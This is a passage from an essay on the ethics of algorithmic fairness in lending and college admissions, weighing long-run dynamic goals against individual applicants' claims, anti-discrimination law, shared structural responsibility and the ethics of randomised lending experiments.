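In their survey, Tang and colleagues illustrate the choice with a music school. They ask whether its admissions committee should compare its decisions with those of an ideal world or try to make next year's admissions less biased than this year's. Removing the effects of race from a forecast resembles the first option, because the analyst imagines a world without those effects and adjusts the forecast to fit it. Dynamic analysis resembles the second, because the analyst studies how a disadvantage arises and which decisions could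 reduce it.

But a dynamic analyst also needs a goal, and a goal such as equal tiers describes an ideal end state and is open to the same objections. A lender in the tier model could bring the groups close together by refusing everyone, and adopting the goal doesn't establish that a lender, rather than a government, should pursue it.

A causal constraint can pass Anderson's test. Suppose women complain that a lender's model lowers their scores because they are women. An auditor confirms this, and the lender corrects the model. The lender has addressed a real complaint by fixing a mechanism it controls, and nobody needed a picture of a perfectly just society to do so. The case is less clear when the effect of sex comes through schools and wages, which the lender does not control.

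Non-ideal theorists still use ideals. Anderson treats them as hypotheses about what would solve a problem, which people should revise if they don't solve it. Schwöbel and Remmers revise an ideal in this way when they discuss company boards. A government could get as many women as men on boards through a permanent quota, even if women's chances of becoming qualified never improved. Schwöbel and Remmers conclude that the better goal is for women to be able to compete for the seats, so that parity would continue after the quota ended. By contrast, a lender that pursues equal tiers regardless of what happens to people in the meantime is still doing ideal theory, even if it uses a simulation.

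### The applicant's claim

One argument for keeping a constraint, whatever the long-run forecast, is that an applicant has a claim against the bank not to be treated worse because of her race. The claim belongs to her as an individual and concerns the decision the bank is making now. If the bank violates it, she is not compensated even if the policy later brings better loans to other members of her group. Rawls objected to utilitarianism on similar grounds. One person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but a society consists of separate people, and those who lose may not be those who gain.

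Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) distinguishes between goals and side constraints. If avoiding discrimination is a goal, a bank may discriminate against one applicant to prevent ten later acts of discrimination, but if it is a side constraint, the bank may not. The uncertainty of long-run forecasts strengthens the case for a constraint, because the applicant's loss is certain and immediate, while the promised benefits may depend on a guess about how much a refusal lowers a credit score.

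The argument does not specify what counts as worse treatment. The applicant in the earlier example scores 60, below the college's cut-off of 65, on a test that lowers her group's scores by 10 points. If she is owed the same decision as anyone else with the same file, the college should reject her, but if she is owed the decision she would have received in the other group, it should admit her.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a third interpretation, that the more basic right is to be treated as an equal, with the same concern and respect as everyone else, which does not always mean getting the same treatment. A college could then favour one group to make society fairer, as long as it gave due weight to the interests of those who lost out. This view permits many dynamic policies that the other two interpretations would forbid. People who agree that applicants have claims may therefore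 still disagree about nearly every disputed policy.

Some claims don't depend on how other people are treated. Fazelpour and Lipton give the example of a judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the facts of the case. The judge treats them all alike, but each can still complain that the judge didn't consider what they deserved.

### A loan that will probably end in default

The main reply to this argument is that a bank can harm the people the constraint is meant to protect if it ignores the later effects of its loans. In the one-round lending models, a bad loan harms the borrower. The point about compensation then does not apply, because the person who gets the loan today is the same person whose score is lower next year.

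Grace is an applicant from the five-band disadvantaged group and has a 40 per cent chance of repaying. When her group is small, demographic parity leads the bank to lend to her. She will probably default, and the loan lowers her score by 60 points on average.

The bank does not seem to have owed Grace this loan. In the same example, it refuses advantaged applicants who have a 50 per cent chance of repaying. If it had refused Grace too, it would not have treated her worse than it treated them. The bank could therefore have violated parity without wronging her.

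If Grace is unlikely to repay a loan only because employers discriminated against her, she has a claim to what Tang and colleagues, following Aristotle, call corrective justice. In corrective justice, a wrongdoer restores the victim to her earlier position. But Grace's claim is against the employers. A loan she probably can't repay would not restore her position, though a grant might.

So the bank should not lend to Grace merely to equalise its rates. This doesn't mean it should always refuse her for her own good. Her credit score doesn't measure her welfare, and she may need the money badly enough to accept the risk, or know something about her prospects that the bank doesn't. Schwöbel and Remmers warn about loans that leave women worse off, but they also think being given an opportunity is usually a benefit. A bank willing to lend could tell her the odds and let her choose.

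The bank's reason for refusing also matters. If it refuses because Grace would probably default, it is responding to her own situation. If it refuses because defaults by people like her would make next year's model less favourable to her group, she loses out for the sake of other people because of the group she belongs to. The objection about compensation then applies, even though the decision is the same.

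For many applicants, the two arguments agree. Suppose the bank approved everyone in either group who had at least a two-thirds chance of repaying. It would accept 40 per cent of the disadvantaged group and 80 per cent of the advantaged one. Equally risky people would get the same decision, and the disadvantaged group's average score would rise as far as lending can raise it, though at some cost to the bank. Someone who thinks groups are owed equal acceptance rates would still object.

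### When the benefits go to other people

The conflict is harder to avoid when a policy helps later generations. Schwöbel and Remmers describe a model by Heidari and Kleinberg (2021) in which an institution allocates opportunities, such as college places, and parents pass on their socio-economic position. The best policy in this model includes affirmative action if the institution counts the successes of later generations, but not if it counts only those of the current one.

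Suppose a college has one place left. If admitted, a well-off applicant has a 75 per cent chance of graduating and a poor applicant has a 70 per cent chance. The well-off applicant's child will have a 60 per cent chance of doing well whatever the college decides. The poor applicant's child will have a 30 per cent chance, or 60 per cent if the parent graduates. Choosing the poor applicant lowers the expected number of graduates by 0.05 and raises the expected number of children who do well by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

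The well-off applicant then loses a place for the benefit of somebody else's child. Whether this wrongs the applicant depends on whether a better chance of graduating gave them a right to the place. It probably didn't if a college may legitimately aim at social mobility. The college in this example also considers background directly. If it instead used race as a stand-in, a poor white applicant could complain that the policy passed over the kind of person it was meant to help.

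### Who may choose the goal

An institution that plans for a future population has to decide what that population should be like. Schwöbel and Remmers mention a study by Kannan, Roth and Ziani (2019) of two goals a college might have for its graduates. One is that equally suited graduates have the same chance of being hired, whatever their group. The other is that employers have no reason to consider a graduate's group. In general the college cannot achieve both, and it can't use a simulation to determine which one to prefer.

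A private lender's standing to make such choices is doubtful. Its customers came for loans, and they can't vote its managers out. The lender may also use a worthy goal to avoid scrutiny. Fazelpour and Lipton point to Pymetrics, a hiring company that called its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on one parity measure. A thirty-year goal would be even harder for outsiders to check.

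A lender affects the population whether or not it intends to. Even a bank that considers only profit helps determine who can build a credit record. Lenders therefore have some duty to find out how their decisions affect people and to avoid causing serious harm, but this duty doesn't give them the right to decide which groups should advance.

Legislatures have a better claim to set such goals because voters can remove legislators, but they still have to justify the means separately. In a 2010 survey that Schwöbel and Remmers cite, 77 per cent of Europeans wanted more women in management, but only 19 per cent favoured legal quotas.

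The law already restricts the separate group cut-offs that many dynamic policies use. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forbids lenders to take race or sex into account in any system for evaluating creditworthiness. Special purpose credit programmes, which serve people who might otherwise not get credit, are an exception, but according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2026), a rule taking effect on 21 July 2026 stops for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two non-profit groups sued in October to overturn the changes. The CFPB's official interpretation extends the ban to neutral criteria that a lender designs as proxies to advantage or disadvantage people by race or sex. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars different cut-off scores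 by race or sex on employment tests, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. In the EU, Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows member states to give specific advantages to the under-represented sex at work, but in its *Abrahamsson* judgment of 2000, the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man. Article 157(4) does not cover race or lending, where EU directives ban direct discrimination but let member states take some positive action.

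These limits also affect attempts to work against the data generating process. A forecast that adds 10 points for members of one group uses group membership just as a separate cut-off does. The single two-thirds cut-off avoids this only if the lender can estimate each person's chance of repaying without using their group.

### Shared responsibility

In their paper on social determinants, Tang and colleagues write that structural injustice can persist even after substantial reform of the prejudices that caused unjust treatment. It may then be impossible to find a wrongdoer who owes the victims a remedy. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young addressed this problem in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011).

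Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she spends her savings on a car. She then finds a flat but can't pay the three months' rent the landlord wants as a deposit. Sandy may become homeless, although everyone she dealt with followed the law and ordinary business practice.

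Young thought that the usual model of responsibility, based on finding someone to blame, doesn't fit such cases. She proposed that everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. How much each person should do depends on their power over the structure, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to organise. Victims share this responsibility too, since they have the strongest interest in change.

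On this account, a bank should help repair the present arrangements because it has power over lending and profits from them. It doesn't have to calculate how much of a gap in credit scores is its fault, or repair the arrangements alone. It might publish data on loan refusals, support better school funding, or work with employers to open up trades where a few families hoard the jobs.

Fazelpour and Lipton's reading of the "impossibility results" in algorithmic fairness supports this division of labour. These theorems show that when groups differ in their outcomes, a model generally cannot satisfy several statistical criteria at once. Fazelpour and Lipton conclude only that a decision-maker who controls just the predictions cannot end every disparity alone, though some readers conclude that fairness is impossible.

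Martha Nussbaum pointed out a weakness in Young's account in her foreword to the book. Young wanted people to look forward and not dwell on guilt. But a bank that ignores its responsibility this year is to blame next year for having ignored it. Without such blame, a bank could acknowledge its share of the responsibility every year and never act on it.

### Experimenting on applicants

A bank that takes its share of responsibility seriously needs to know what effects its loans have, and it can learn this most reliably by making some decisions at random. When no data exist, Schwöbel and Remmers suggest trying out a policy and measuring its effects, within ethical limits that they don't specify. They also note that random decisions may count as fair if everyone has the same chance.

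An equal chance is not enough to make an experiment acceptable, because it answers only the complaint that some people were treated worse than others. A bank that lent at random to people with a 20 per cent chance of repaying would treat them all alike but harm most of those who received loans. Medical researchers have a stricter standard called equipoise, under which they assign patients to treatments at random only when experts are genuinely unsure which treatment is better.

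Suppose a bank refuses everyone with a credit score of 600 and does not know whether they would repay 50 or 75 per cent of the time. A loan would lower their scores by 37.5 points on average in the first case and raise them by 18.75 in the second. Because the bank does not know which is true, there is a case for lending to 100 of these applicants at random. But between 25 and 50 of them would probably default, so the bank should tell all 100 beforehand that it is testing whether such loans work. It could also promise not to report defaults to the credit bureau. That would protect the borrowers, but it would also weaken their incentive to repay, which would distort the result.

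Random refusals are harder to justify, because the bank would have to turn away people it expects to benefit from a loan in order to learn what a refusal does. Tracking what happens to the people it already refuses would be less harmful, even if it gave a less certain answer. If the bank can fund only some of a group of equally good applicants, it could also choose among them by lot, since it would have to refuse some of them anyway.

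Disadvantaged groups would bear most of the burden of experimental loans to low scorers, while much of the benefit would go to later applicants. The applicant's claim was meant to rule out this exchange between present and future people. But a bank that never experiments may keep refusing people who would have repaid. The objection to such experiments is weakest when the bank has good reason to expect the loan to help the borrower, and when the bank, rather than the borrower, bears the loss if it is wrong.

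The bank cannot get each resident's consent when it wants to learn how a whole district responds to a lower cut-off. Residents who never apply for a loan might still see their rents rise or local businesses fail. The decision to run such a trial seems to belong to a public authority that the residents can vote out.
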